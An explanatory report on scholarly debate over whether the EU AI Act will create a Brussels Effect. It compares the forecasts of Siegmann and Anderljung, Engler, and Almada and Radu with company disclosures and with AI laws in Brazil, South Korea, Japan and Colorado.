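# Scholarly assessments of whether the EU AI Act will produce a Brussels Effect

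## What a Brussels Effect is and what the AI Act requires

The Brussels Effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU's borders, mainly because companies want to sell to European customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the idea in a 2012 article and developed it in a 2020 book, whose cases include EU rules on chemicals, toy safety, genetically modified food and personal data. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is a newer candidate. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. Legislators agreed on a compromise text by early 2024, adopted the Act that June and amended it in July 2026. Some European politicians wanted an AI law with worldwide influence from the outset. In 2019, Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, called for an AI counterpart to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data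 protection law.

Three studies have asked whether the AI Act will have that influence. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined the Commission's 2021 proposal and tentatively concluded that companies and governments abroad would follow parts of it. Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), studied the same proposal and expected a more limited effect than EU policymakers did. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, studied the compromise text of early 2024 and argued that the Act's success abroad would also spread its weak protection of fundamental rights. The difference in versions matters because only the 2024 text had dedicated rules for the large general-purpose models that now dominate discussion of AI.

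### De facto and de jure effects

A de facto Brussels Effect occurs when companies follow EU rules outside the EU even though no law there requires it. A de jure Brussels Effect occurs when other governments adopt laws influenced by EU law.

Siegmann and Anderljung break the de facto effect into two business decisions. When the EU introduces a rule, a multinational company must first decide whether the European market is still worth serving. If it stays, it must decide whether to sell the EU-compliant version elsewhere or keep a different version for the rest of the world, which they call differentiation. A de facto effect occurs only when a company stays and does not differentiate.

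The GDPR is the usual example of a Brussels Effect. Engler describes how many of the world's websites asked all their visitors for consent to cookies and to the processing of personal data, rather than build a separate process for Europeans, which is the de facto effect. The de jure effect often comes afterwards, because a multinational that has standardised on the European rule has reason to oppose any foreign law that conflicts with it. Many countries, as well as California, have since passed data protection laws that resemble the GDPR. China's 2021 law is one of them, though it protects citizens only against private companies and not against the state.

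Siegmann and Anderljung also credit the GDPR with both de facto and de jure effects, including changes to products offered in several countries outside the EU. They add that some big technology companies have since argued for a US federal equivalent. That fits Engler's account of why the de jure effect tends to follow the de facto one.

The three studies use the term "Brussels Effect" differently, which accounts for some of their apparent disagreement. Siegmann and Anderljung apply it to any diffusion of EU regulation, whether or not market forces cause it, and treat it as a matter of degree. Engler reserves it for cases in which the EU sets a worldwide standard on its own because of its market of 450 million consumers. If a country borrows an idea from the AI Act because its officials like it, Siegmann and Anderljung would count that as a Brussels Effect, but it is unclear whether Engler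 would. Like Engler, Almada and Radu treat the effect as a market mechanism, though they accept that governments may copy EU law for other reasons, such as political pressure to catch up with technology.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's theory also specifies when to expect the effect. Almada and Radu list the five conditions that the scholarship following her work has settled on:

- Market size. The EU must have enough customers, with enough money, that companies would rather comply than leave.
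- Regulatory capacity. EU institutions need the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- Stringency. EU rules must be stricter than other countries' rules on at least some points, since otherwise a company that obeyed its home rules would have nothing to change.
- Inelastic targets. The company or product must be unable to slip out from under the rule, for instance by supplying European customers from an office abroad.
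- Non-divisibility. It must be difficult or expensive for a company to make one version for Europe and another for everywhere else.

Scholars use "inelastic" in two senses. For Almada and Radu, it means that a provider cannot avoid the law, either by operating from elsewhere or by getting its product into a more lightly regulated category. Siegmann and Anderljung, who split most of Bradford's conditions into smaller components, use the word as economists do, to mean that demand and supply change little when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse. A law could meet only one of these conditions. For example, a provider may have no legal way around the AI Act but still lose so many European customers to higher prices that it leaves the European market.

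A stricter rule has more potential for influence abroad, but it also costs more to follow, and at some point the cost exceeds the value of the market.

### Customers, producers and the location of AI developers

None of the five conditions requires the regulated companies to be European. The EU's leverage is its power to keep products off the European market, and it has that power over European and foreign sellers alike. Engler gives the examples of American medical devices, Japanese robotic arms and Chinese vehicles, which must already meet EU safety rules to be sold in the EU. The GDPR worked in the same way on large American internet companies. The theory requires, however, that some companies sell both inside and outside the EU. If every firm in an industry sells only at home, as Siegmann and Anderljung note is mostly true of the metal industry, EU rules cannot spread abroad through those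 firms.

Almada and Radu observe that the companies leading AI development are mostly based outside the EU. This is therefore not an objection to the theory, but it still raises a question for at least three reasons.

Siegmann and Anderljung argue that the absolute size of the EU market affects whether a company stays, while its size relative to other markets affects whether the company sells the compliant version of its product elsewhere. A developer with most of its customers outside Europe might well stay in the EU but sell the compliant version only there.

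Siegmann and Anderljung think governments are more likely to copy the Act where no large domestic AI companies exist to oppose it. The United States has such companies, so the location of developers matters more for the de jure effect than for the de facto one.

Finally, foreign companies and governments help shape the rules. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. Engler points out that these bodies work closely with international ones, where foreign firms and governments take part. A standard developed this way may well spread around the world without being purely European.

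### What the Act requires

The Act's first article lists bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules for certain systems and rules for general-purpose models (*EU AI Act*, 2024, in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). The duties for AI systems depend mostly on what people use the system for. A system that ranks job applicants faces heavy duties, while most others face none. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate from the time of the proposal that 85% of AI systems would fall outside the Act's requirements.

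The bans cover uses that legislators considered unacceptable, such as certain forms of social scoring and detecting employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, added two more bans, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on those that generate realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these new bans if such output is the system's purpose, or if it is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

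Under that second test, a general image generator stays lawful if its provider builds in adequate protection, so these bans are not flat prohibitions. The amendment's recitals mention cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which a company would have to do twice to maintain two versions. They also mention filters on prompts and outputs, which a company could more easily switch on for Europe alone. Whether the new bans have any influence elsewhere will therefore depend partly on which safeguards providers choose.

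The Act deals mostly with high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device or a toy. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses that the Act lists under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The 2026 amendment largely removed machinery from this scheme, and the Commission must instead write comparable AI requirements into the EU's machinery law.

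The provider is the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. It must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The system must also meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before sale, it has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. Almada and Radu note that providers usually carry out this check themselves, though some systems need an outside assessor. After sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system and correct any problems, or risk fines and the loss of access to the EU market.

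The transparency duties are lighter. Users must be told that they are talking to a chatbot unless this is obvious, deepfakes must be labelled, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must make the output detectable as artificial.

Negotiators added rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for what many researchers call foundation models, during the negotiations. The Act defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many other products. A model becomes an "AI system" once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. All providers of these models must disclose certain information, and providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have extra duties.

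### Legal reach is not a Brussels Effect

The Act directly binds many companies outside Europe. It applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is headquartered. It also applies to providers and users of AI systems in other countries if the system's output is used in the EU. The 2026 amendment did not change this reach, according to the consolidated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. Exceptions include purely military uses and systems developed solely for scientific research.

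The Act's reach over foreign companies is different from a Brussels Effect. Suppose a company in Texas scores job applications for an employer in Paris. The Act covers that work, so the company is obeying the law if it documents and tests its software accordingly. If it then does the same for job applications in Ohio, where no law requires it, that is a de facto Brussels Effect. An American developer's compliance for its European customers is therefore weak evidence for the theory, and researchers need to look at how it treats everyone else.

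Almada and Radu argue that the Act's extraterritorial reach helps to satisfy the Brussels Effect's condition of inelastic targets, because a provider operating from abroad must still comply unless it gives up its European customers.

### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and the 2026 amendment changed the schedule. The European Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and the member states' governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Legislators said they changed the schedule because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance needlessly expensive. The dates below follow the amended law and the European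 Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of these, of the original bans and of the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; the duty to make AI-generated content detectable, for systems already on sale before August 2026 |
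| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The delay is sixteen months for the listed uses, such as hiring, and a year for regulated products. A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

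The 2022 forecasts are hard to test because they are largely about high-risk systems, and no company has yet had to follow the high-risk rules.

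## The 2022 forecasts of whether companies would follow the Act outside Europe

For now, the two 2022 studies have to be judged mostly on their reasoning about why a company would extend European rules to customers elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung give more detailed reasoning than Engler. In their account, a company chooses the more profitable option both when it decides whether to stay in the EU and when it decides whether to sell one version of its product or two.

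### Staying in the EU

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU market was large enough to make leaving unattractive. They put its share of the world AI market at 15% or more, after comparing estimates based on AI spending (about 20% in 2021), software sales (22%) and GDP (15%). Companies would have to weigh access to that market against the cost of compliance. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that the Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study for the Commission gave a figure as high as 17%.

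They also cite venture capitalists who estimated the average AI company's profit margin at 50–60%, and they estimate that a 10% rise in costs could cut it to 40–50%. That looks slightly too pessimistic. A company with a 50% margin spends 50 to earn 100, so a 10% rise in its costs would leave a margin of 45%. A company that starts at 60% would keep 56%. On either calculation, a typical firm would still find Europe worth serving.

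European consumers cannot easily escape the rules by buying from abroad, since the Act covers imports. Siegmann and Anderljung worried more about a gradual loss, in which companies launch elsewhere first and small firms never reach Europe. A 2026 review by the law firm Slaughter and May, *The EU AI Act*, similarly warns that uncertainty about the Act's reach could lead some providers to delay features for European customers or withhold them.

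### One version or two

A company that stays has already paid the fixed cost of making its product comply with EU law, so that cost drops out of the second decision. What remains is a comparison of profits outside the EU. In symbols, selling one version wins if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

On the left, R₁ is the revenue abroad from the EU-compliant product, and V₁ is its variable compliance cost there, which grows with the number of customers. On the right, R₂ is the revenue abroad from a non-compliant product, V₂ is the variable cost of meeting foreign rules, F is the fixed cost of meeting them, and D is the duplication cost of maintaining two products. F appears only on the right because Siegmann and Anderljung assume, for simplicity, that any product that satisfies EU law also satisfies every other country's.

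Suppose a hypothetical company could earn 98 abroad from a compliant product, which would cost 3 to keep compliant there, or 100 from a non-compliant version. Its only other cost is duplication, the cost of offering two versions. Offering one version is more profitable if duplication costs 10 (95 versus 90), but offering two is more profitable if it costs 0.5 (99.5 versus 95). The company switches at a duplication cost of 5, the sum of the 2 it would lose in sales and the 3 it would spend on compliance.

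The size of the foreign market also matters. If the same company sold three times as much abroad, a separate version would save it 15 instead of 5, while the cost of duplication might stay at 10. The company would then earn more with two versions (290) than with one (285).

Outside Europe, a product that complies with the Act may sell as well as one that does not, or better. Customers in Australia and New Zealand already see the EU's CE mark, the label on products that meet its safety rules, as a sign of quality. Customers may also resent getting a worse version. Campaigners criticised Nestlé, for example, for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. But a company that complies everywhere may lose sales to rivals that do not. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expect companies to sell one version worldwide more often in industries with a few large firms, which can all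 make the same choice. Google and Facebook, for example, both applied an EU code of conduct on hate speech worldwide.

V₁ is easy to underestimate because software costs a lot to develop but little to copy. Compliance, however, can require staff. One 2021 report estimated that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, a workforce that grows with the number of users. The Act's requirements for human oversight and for monitoring after sale could also require more staff as the number of users grows.

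### Early and late forks

The cost of maintaining two versions of a system depends mainly on how early in development they diverge. A developer designs a system, collects data, trains a model, perhaps fine-tunes it for a particular use, tests it and puts it behind an interface. If a European rule forces a change in the data, the developer has to repeat every later step to keep a second version. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early forking. The Act's requirement for representative data could cause it if a system's original training data were not representative enough. A rule that the developer can satisfy with fine-tuning, an output filter or a line of text on the screen causes a late fork, which is much cheaper.

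Tesla's Autopilot is an example of a late fork. After a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

An early fork does not always favour a single version. The Act requires the data for high-risk systems to reflect the geographical setting in which people will use them. If regulators read this strictly, as requiring training on European data alone, keeping two versions would be expensive (raising D in the inequality), but the European version might not suit users elsewhere (lowering R₁).

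### The forecasts by category

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to each part of the Commission's proposal:

- Medical devices, toys and machinery: a de facto effect is likely, as long as the Act adds something to existing product law. A few multinationals dominate some of these industries.
- Software for hiring, firing and allocating tasks: plausible. It depends on whether customers see compliance as an improvement and on how regional the industry is.
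- Remote biometric identification and legal software: possible, if the EU's requirements become the accepted standard for contentious uses.
- Government uses, education and credit scoring: unlikely. Governments prefer local suppliers, and differing national rules already keep most credit checks within one country.
- Notices that tell people they are dealing with AI: a weak effect at most, unless customers come to see them as a sign of quality.

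Their forecasts about the transparency duties are not quite consistent. In their summary, they give a "modest chance" that companies will label AI content in other countries too, but in their table of conclusions, they rate an effect from these duties as likely for some systems.

Engler divided the Act differently. He also expected companies to comply worldwide for regulated products, because factories make these goods in large volumes and each variation needs its own production and testing. But he doubted that the EU would write the rules alone, because foreign firms and governments influence technical standards.

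For AI in services such as hiring and education, Engler distinguished international platforms from software that a vendor builds for one customer or place. LinkedIn is his example of a platform. Its algorithms for placing job advertisements and recommending candidates learn from a single worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe would tend to affect users everywhere. A vendor of hiring software may build a separate model for each employer, job opening or region, and can follow the Act only for its European models. Schools likewise tend to run educational software separately in each place.

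Engler thought such vendors might still follow the Act's cheaper requirements outside Europe. Once a company has written code to log a system's performance, it can easily reuse that code everywhere. Human oversight and active quality management cost more, and he expected many companies not to offer them where no law required it.

### Where the forecasters disagree

Siegmann and Anderljung, whose report came out two months after Engler's paper, agree that a change to the foundations of LinkedIn's algorithms would probably reach all users. But they argue that LinkedIn could meet some requirements by using filters, fine-tuning or human reviewers only in Europe.

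Engler and Anderljung debated each other that November in *Policy Debate* (2022), an online event held by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank. They expected the same behaviour from medical device manufacturers. Anderljung thought manufacturers would apply the requirements globally, and Engler agreed that they would want a single process. Engler's objection was about who sets the rules. The United States makes more medical technology than any other country and sells more of it to the EU than to any other export market, and its firms have succeeded partly by meeting European standards and partly by influencing them. Engler called whether the result still counts as a Brussels Effect "a definitional issue", and Anderljung had suggested earlier in the debate that the two might disagree only on how to summarise their views.

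On products, Siegmann and Anderljung disagree with Engler mostly about what counts as a Brussels Effect. If an American manufacturer helps write a European standard and then follows it in Ohio, Siegmann and Anderljung can call that a Brussels Effect, but Engler need not, because he reserves the term for rules the EU sets alone. Evidence about the manufacturer's behaviour could not settle this difference in definition.

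Both sides may also be too confident about products. The Act regulates the AI inside a device, and Tesla's update shows that a company can build identical hardware and still vary the software by region. The forecast may well hold for medical devices, because testing and approving two versions of their software would cost more than switching off a feature in a car. But the production line is a weaker argument for the forecast than either side suggested.

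They disagree more substantially about hiring and management software. Engler argued in the debate that vendors already tailor hiring models to each employer, job, language and local law, so another version for Europe would cost little. This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's own framework, which predicts that companies with different versions of a product will keep them. Engler's distinction between platforms and local software therefore seems more useful here than a single verdict of "plausible" for the whole category, though this depends on how vendors build their products. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that even a regional industry can spread EU rules if its firms all rely on the same large model and the rules change that model.

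Both men gave Uber as an example of a company whose response they could not predict. A change made for Europe would probably spread if Uber assigns rides with one algorithm worldwide, but probably not if it uses many local ones. Engler was also unsure about management software that a multinational uses across its offices. The vendor might comply everywhere so that its clients can use the product freely in Europe, or it might charge more for European use. Someone with access to these companies' systems could answer such questions, but they can't be answered from the definition of a Brussels Effect.

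They also differ over risk management, the process of finding and reducing a system's risks. Siegmann and Anderljung list it among the requirements most likely to spread. In the debate, Engler named it and human oversight as requirements companies might skip outside the EU because of the cost. Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis partly supports him, since they concede that companies would probably need extra staff to extend risk management worldwide.

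On chatbot notices, by contrast, Engler expected more influence than Siegmann and Anderljung did. He thought notices would appear on most websites worldwide, because adding one is trivial and nobody would build a separate chatbot for European visitors to avoid it. Siegmann and Anderljung answered that because a notice is so easy to add, it is also easy to show only to Europeans. A website can check the location of a visitor's internet address and add a line of text.

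Their reply is sound but limited. When V₁ and D are both close to zero, the choice depends on how customers react rather than on cost. A company has reason to confine a notice to Europe if it thinks the notice puts people off, but will show it everywhere if it thinks customers like it or would find its absence dishonest. Engler expected less spread among smartphone apps, since companies often already have separate apps for different countries. His forecast for websites depends on companies not bothering to separate their visitors, which is believable for a small business but less so for one that already adapts its site by country.

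### What companies have done so far

The forecasts about high-risk systems cannot yet be checked, because the duties for medical devices, hiring, management software, biometrics and credit scoring have not started. Once they do, new products will provide the clearest tests, since older ones are largely exempt. Machinery, which Siegmann and Anderljung considered one of the likelier cases, is now mostly outside the high-risk scheme.

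Engler's forecast about standards cannot be tested until the standards are ready. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, but they missed the August 2025 deadline. A year later, the law firm Slaughter and May still saw no sign of the technical standards for high-risk systems.

One widely quoted figure seems to show that companies have prepared early. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026), a report for the broadcaster Euronews, described a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of those that cite the Act in their public disclosures about AI governance, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation called this evidence of a Brussels Effect that is "not yet broad-based".

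Only 13% of the sample had any formal framework for governing AI, 53% of those cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it were based outside the EU. That 47% therefore represents roughly 96 companies, or about 3% of the sample. It is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all 2,973 companies is based outside the EU. If that share were 80%, for instance, European companies would be several times as likely as others to cite the Act.

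Hajdari writes that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the Act also binds foreign companies that serve Europe, so being headquartered elsewhere does not show that a company is exempt. Many of the American companies that cite the Act serve Europe, and some may only be describing how they will comply there. Hajdari also gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules, although the amendment postponing them had taken effect three days before the article was published.

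The data record what companies disclose. They come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative, the project behind the foundation's earlier report, *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). Thomson Reuters says that report used publicly available information. A company can therefore be counted in the 47% for mentioning the Act in a policy document, even if it has not changed a product anywhere.

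The figures on what companies do are much less impressive. Across the whole sample, 12.4% had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to apply it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Foreign companies that cited the Act did better than European ones on the basics, such as having an AI strategy and board oversight. This fits Engler's expectation that companies would adopt the cheap parts of the Act and leave the expensive ones, but companies in the EU are not yet required to adopt the expensive parts either.

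There is some evidence that companies split their products when they dislike a European rule. An outside contributor to The Brussels Times argues in *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* that some American firms responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning their services only for Europeans. The contributor still expects the AI Act to have more influence outside Europe, because running separate governance systems for different markets may prove too complex and risky, but gives no example of a changed product.

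Siegmann and Anderljung's forecasts for management software and biometrics rely partly on EU compliance attracting customers. The law firm Slaughter and May adds a reason to doubt that it will. Its lawyers, who advise companies affected by the Act, have the impression that many struggle to see how the label "high-risk" could help them sell a product, and that the label causes more alarm than enthusiasm. They think this may change once technical standards exist and meeting them becomes a mark of quality.

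Observers can begin to check only the forecast about transparency notices, since those duties already apply. Amy Worley, a data protection officer at the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, says in Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) that the notices have already spread. This mildly supports Engler, but Worley gives no count, and a notice that only Europeans see would show only that a company is complying with the Act. Other laws, such as California's bot disclosure law, could also explain notices on American websites. Siegmann and Anderljung named that law as a possible rival to the Act in inspiring similar laws elsewhere.

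The duty to make AI-generated content detectable may have more influence than the notices. Both 2022 studies expected transparency to require only superficial changes. For plain text, however, Slaughter and May explain that the more advanced watermarks alter a model's choice of words, and that serving different models to different regions can take a great deal of computing power. A company may then find it cheaper to watermark text for everyone. The law firm suspects that Anthropic may have chosen to watermark its models' text worldwide for this reason, more than from any wish to follow European rules. That would still fit Siegmann and Anderljung's account, in which a de facto Brussels Effect normally comes about because companies save the cost of a second version.

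## Whether other governments will copy the Act, and what copying would spread

A foreign law modelled on the Act would last longer than a company's decision to extend European rules to all its customers, which the company can reverse at any time. The law would also bind local firms that sell nothing in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung called such laws likely for parts of the Act in the summary of their report, but in the body they called them only "plausible" and added that the effect was "far from certain".

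Siegmann and Anderljung also warn against treating every similar law as a copy. Two governments that face the same problem may independently pass similar laws, so showing a de jure Brussels Effect requires evidence that the EU helped cause the foreign law. They suggest checking who acted first and tracing how European ideas reached the foreign legislators. The order of adoption is only a rough guide, because legislators elsewhere were discussing the Act long before the EU adopted it.

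### Four routes into foreign law

Siegmann and Anderljung expected voluntary copying to matter most. A government is more likely to copy the EU if it already worries about the same problem, if the EU has legislated first and if the EU promotes its approach abroad. There is a precedent in AI ethics, where many ideas from guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019 reappeared in the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Those principles were signed by 42 countries, but neither document is binding.

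They thought the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would spread more easily than its structure as a single law covering every industry. A country that leaves AI to its existing regulators of medicine, finance and transport has little use for such a law, but it must still decide what to require of high-risk systems and could copy the Act's list.

The EU can also spread its rules through international negotiation. It has long had influence in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), partly because the United States develops product standards in a less centralised way. Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to have less influence over AI standards, which both China and the United States increasingly treated as a matter of national security.

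Third, multinationals may lobby other governments to copy the Act, because a company that already follows EU rules everywhere gains if its local competitors have to bear the same cost. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case of this. European companies subject to an EU environmental management scheme worked with the green movement to promote it, and in 1996 ISO adopted a standard copied from the scheme. ISO standards are voluntary, so this case is weak evidence that lobbying would lead governments to pass laws.

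Finally, the EU can offer easier market access to countries that adopt equivalent laws. Under the GDPR, personal data can flow freely to a country whose protections the Commission considers adequate, and Japan strengthened its privacy rules before obtaining such a decision. The AI Act offers no comparable reward, so Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that this route would matter much. Anda Bologa reports for the Center for European Policy Analysis that Norway is adopting the Act. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members take on most single-market law by treaty, so its decision is little evidence of the Act's appeal.

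### Forecasts for trading partners, China and the United States

Siegmann and Anderljung thought countries that trade heavily with the EU had the most reason to copy the Act, because conflicting requirements would make that trade harder. They also expected copying mainly in countries with less geopolitical power.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the Act. China had already borrowed from EU rules on competition, chemicals, toy safety and the labelling of genetically modified food. But by 2022 it was also writing its own AI rules, including some for recommendation algorithms, which left less for it to borrow. Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect China to copy any limits on the state's use of AI.

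The US federal government has rarely followed EU law, but states have done so more often. Reformers in California, Massachusetts and Maine, for example, cited the EU's chemicals regulation. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought European AI rules would most plausibly reach federal law through the states. Companies would oppose a strict state law at first, but once it had passed, many would ask Congress for a similar national one.

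### The Brussels side-effect

Almada and Radu ask what other countries would adopt if they copied the Act. Their argument starts with the EU's limited powers. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it authority, and the aim of protecting fundamental rights does not by itself provide that authority. Legislators therefore based nearly all of the Act on the EU's power to harmonise rules in the single market. They chose to do this through product safety law, in which the EU had decades of experience.

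Product safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a medical pump because engineers can estimate how often it will give the wrong dose and how badly patients would suffer. Almada and Radu argue that it works much less well for many harms to rights, because some are hard to measure and others build up from practices that each do little damage. For example, an employer might use one program to time breaks, another to log keystrokes and a third to score the tone of messages. Each program could look harmless in its own assessment even though together they leave employees with almost no privacy.

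Almada and Radu are also concerned about who interprets the rules. The Act states its requirements in abstract terms, so each provider must work out what they mean for its software. A provider that misreads the law may build the mistake into a large system that is slow to change. Technical standards and certification can supply more detail, but private bodies produce them, usually in technical language and with little public involvement. Almada and Radu doubt that these bodies have the legitimacy to decide what fundamental rights require.

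These weaknesses could spread in two ways. In the corporate version, companies follow the Act's technical standards worldwide. Because the EU has a reputation for strictness, customers and the public assume that a compliant system respects people's rights. Developers concentrate on what the standards cover, and other harms are discovered only after they happen. In the legislative version, a government copies the Act, including its gaps. Almada and Radu think this is less likely, because most countries do not share the EU's constitutional limits and can protect rights directly. But they suggest that a government short of technical expertise might leave the difficult work to the EU.

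Almada and Radu still agree with the two 2022 studies that a limited Brussels Effect is likely, and they expect the EU's approach to high-risk AI to shape practice worldwide. They do not expect the market to spread the Act's bans, since a company can keep selling a banned system wherever it remains legal. The side-effect depends on this limited influence, because the Act could not weaken rights abroad if it had no influence there.

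Whether the side-effect would leave people worse off depends on what they would have had otherwise. A country with no AI law would probably gain some protection from even an imperfect copy. People would be worse off if the copy displaced a stronger law, or if they believed a problem had gone away because a system was certified. Almada and Radu give a plausible account of how certification could mislead people in this way, but they do not document a case. They also say little about the parts of the Act that resemble rights law more than product safety law, such as the right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the requirement that public bodies and some companies assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such systems.

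### The Council of Europe convention

Almada and Radu's main example is the AI treaty that the Council of Europe began preparing in 2019. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The treaty's December 2023 draft set out principles such as dignity, privacy and non-discrimination for every AI system within its scope. The AI Act instead sorts systems by risk, and the rules for each system depend on its risk level. A treaty based on human rights could therefore have covered some of what the Act missed.

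In November 2022, EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention on the EU's behalf. The draft instructions called for a risk-based treaty that was fully compatible with the AI Act and gave an important role to technical standards and certification. Almada and Radu feared that the EU would use the convention as another way to spread the Act. They do not call this a Brussels Effect, because the EU was bargaining with other governments rather than relying on the market. But they argue that such bargaining and the Brussels Effect reinforce each other, since governments that expect the Act to become a global standard have more reason to accept the EU's terms.

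The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI. The final text only partly confirms Almada and Radu's fear. It requires countries to manage risks in proportion to their severity and likelihood, as the EU wanted. But it keeps the general principles, has no list of high-risk uses and no conformity assessment, and leaves each country to consider whether to ban any uses. The EU secured compatibility partly through a clause that lets its members apply EU rules in their dealings with one another. This protects the Act but does not spread its rules to other countries.

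The EU wanted the convention to be stronger on private companies than some of the other negotiating governments did. Those governments wanted to leave companies out, and Almada and Radu cite a news report that the EU was preparing to resist. Under the resulting compromise, Article 3 applies the convention's rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a country must address the risks, but it can choose between applying the convention's principles and obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". This discretion is the convention's most obvious weakness, and it came from resistance to the EU's position, not from the product safety approach.

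The convention also lets any country give people more protection than it requires. That supports the most natural reply to Almada and Radu, that other legislators can borrow the useful parts of the Act and add the rights the EU could not. Almada and Radu accept that this is possible, and Brazil has been trying to do it.

### What other governments have done

Brazil offers the best evidence of direct influence. Siegmann and Anderljung report that in 2022 the member of Congress responsible for an AI bill in the lower house named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration for proposed changes. A Senate bill from 2023 divides AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the Act does. The bill's individual rights are a Brazilian addition. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, describes the bill as an EU-inspired framework that tries to strengthen the protection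 of fundamental rights.

Brazil's Senate approved the AI bill in late 2024, after industry pressure had weakened some of its high-risk provisions. As of 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues still listed it among bills that had not become law. Brazil's binding rules on AI are much narrower and include one resolution on the courts' use of AI and another on synthetic material in election campaigns. Both respond to familiar local problems, and their subject alone is not evidence of EU influence.

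South Korea has gone further than Brazil. It passed a general AI law in December 2024, which took effect in January 2026. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess the risks of general-purpose AI. The Korean law's category of "high-impact" systems resembles the Act's high-risk category, and the law also has transparency duties and a threshold for powerful models.

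South Korea may well have borrowed some of this, but its law lacks the most distinctive parts of the EU's approach. According to CEPA, developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the science ministry and can seek outside certification, but they face no heavy inspection before launch. The law has no equivalent of the EU's bans. Its fines stop at 30 million won (about €21,000), while the most serious breaches of the EU Act can cost a company 7% of its worldwide turnover, which would be €70 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion.

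South Korea's threshold for powerful models is weak evidence that it copied the Act. The threshold depends on the amount of computation used in training, an idea that appeared in an American executive order in October 2023, before EU negotiators agreed on their own version. Labelling deepfakes is also weak evidence, because it is an obvious response to them. South Korea seems to have taken some vocabulary from Europe but designed a different kind of law.

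Japan has copied even less of the Act. Its parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes research and use and contains no penalties. Schwab and colleagues found that Japan had guidance in all four areas they examined, from risk assessment to incident reporting, but no binding rules on general-purpose AI in any of them. Japan was willing to change its privacy law when the EU offered freer data flows in return, but it had no such incentive with AI. Its different response fits Siegmann and Anderljung's doubts about that route.

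For a time, Colorado looked like the strongest American example. In 2024, it became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on "high-risk" AI systems, and one law firm titled its briefing "From Brussels to Boulder". Colorado passed its law shortly before the EU formally adopted the AI Act, but Almada points out that the state's legislators introduced their bill after the EU's proposal and were arguably influenced by it.

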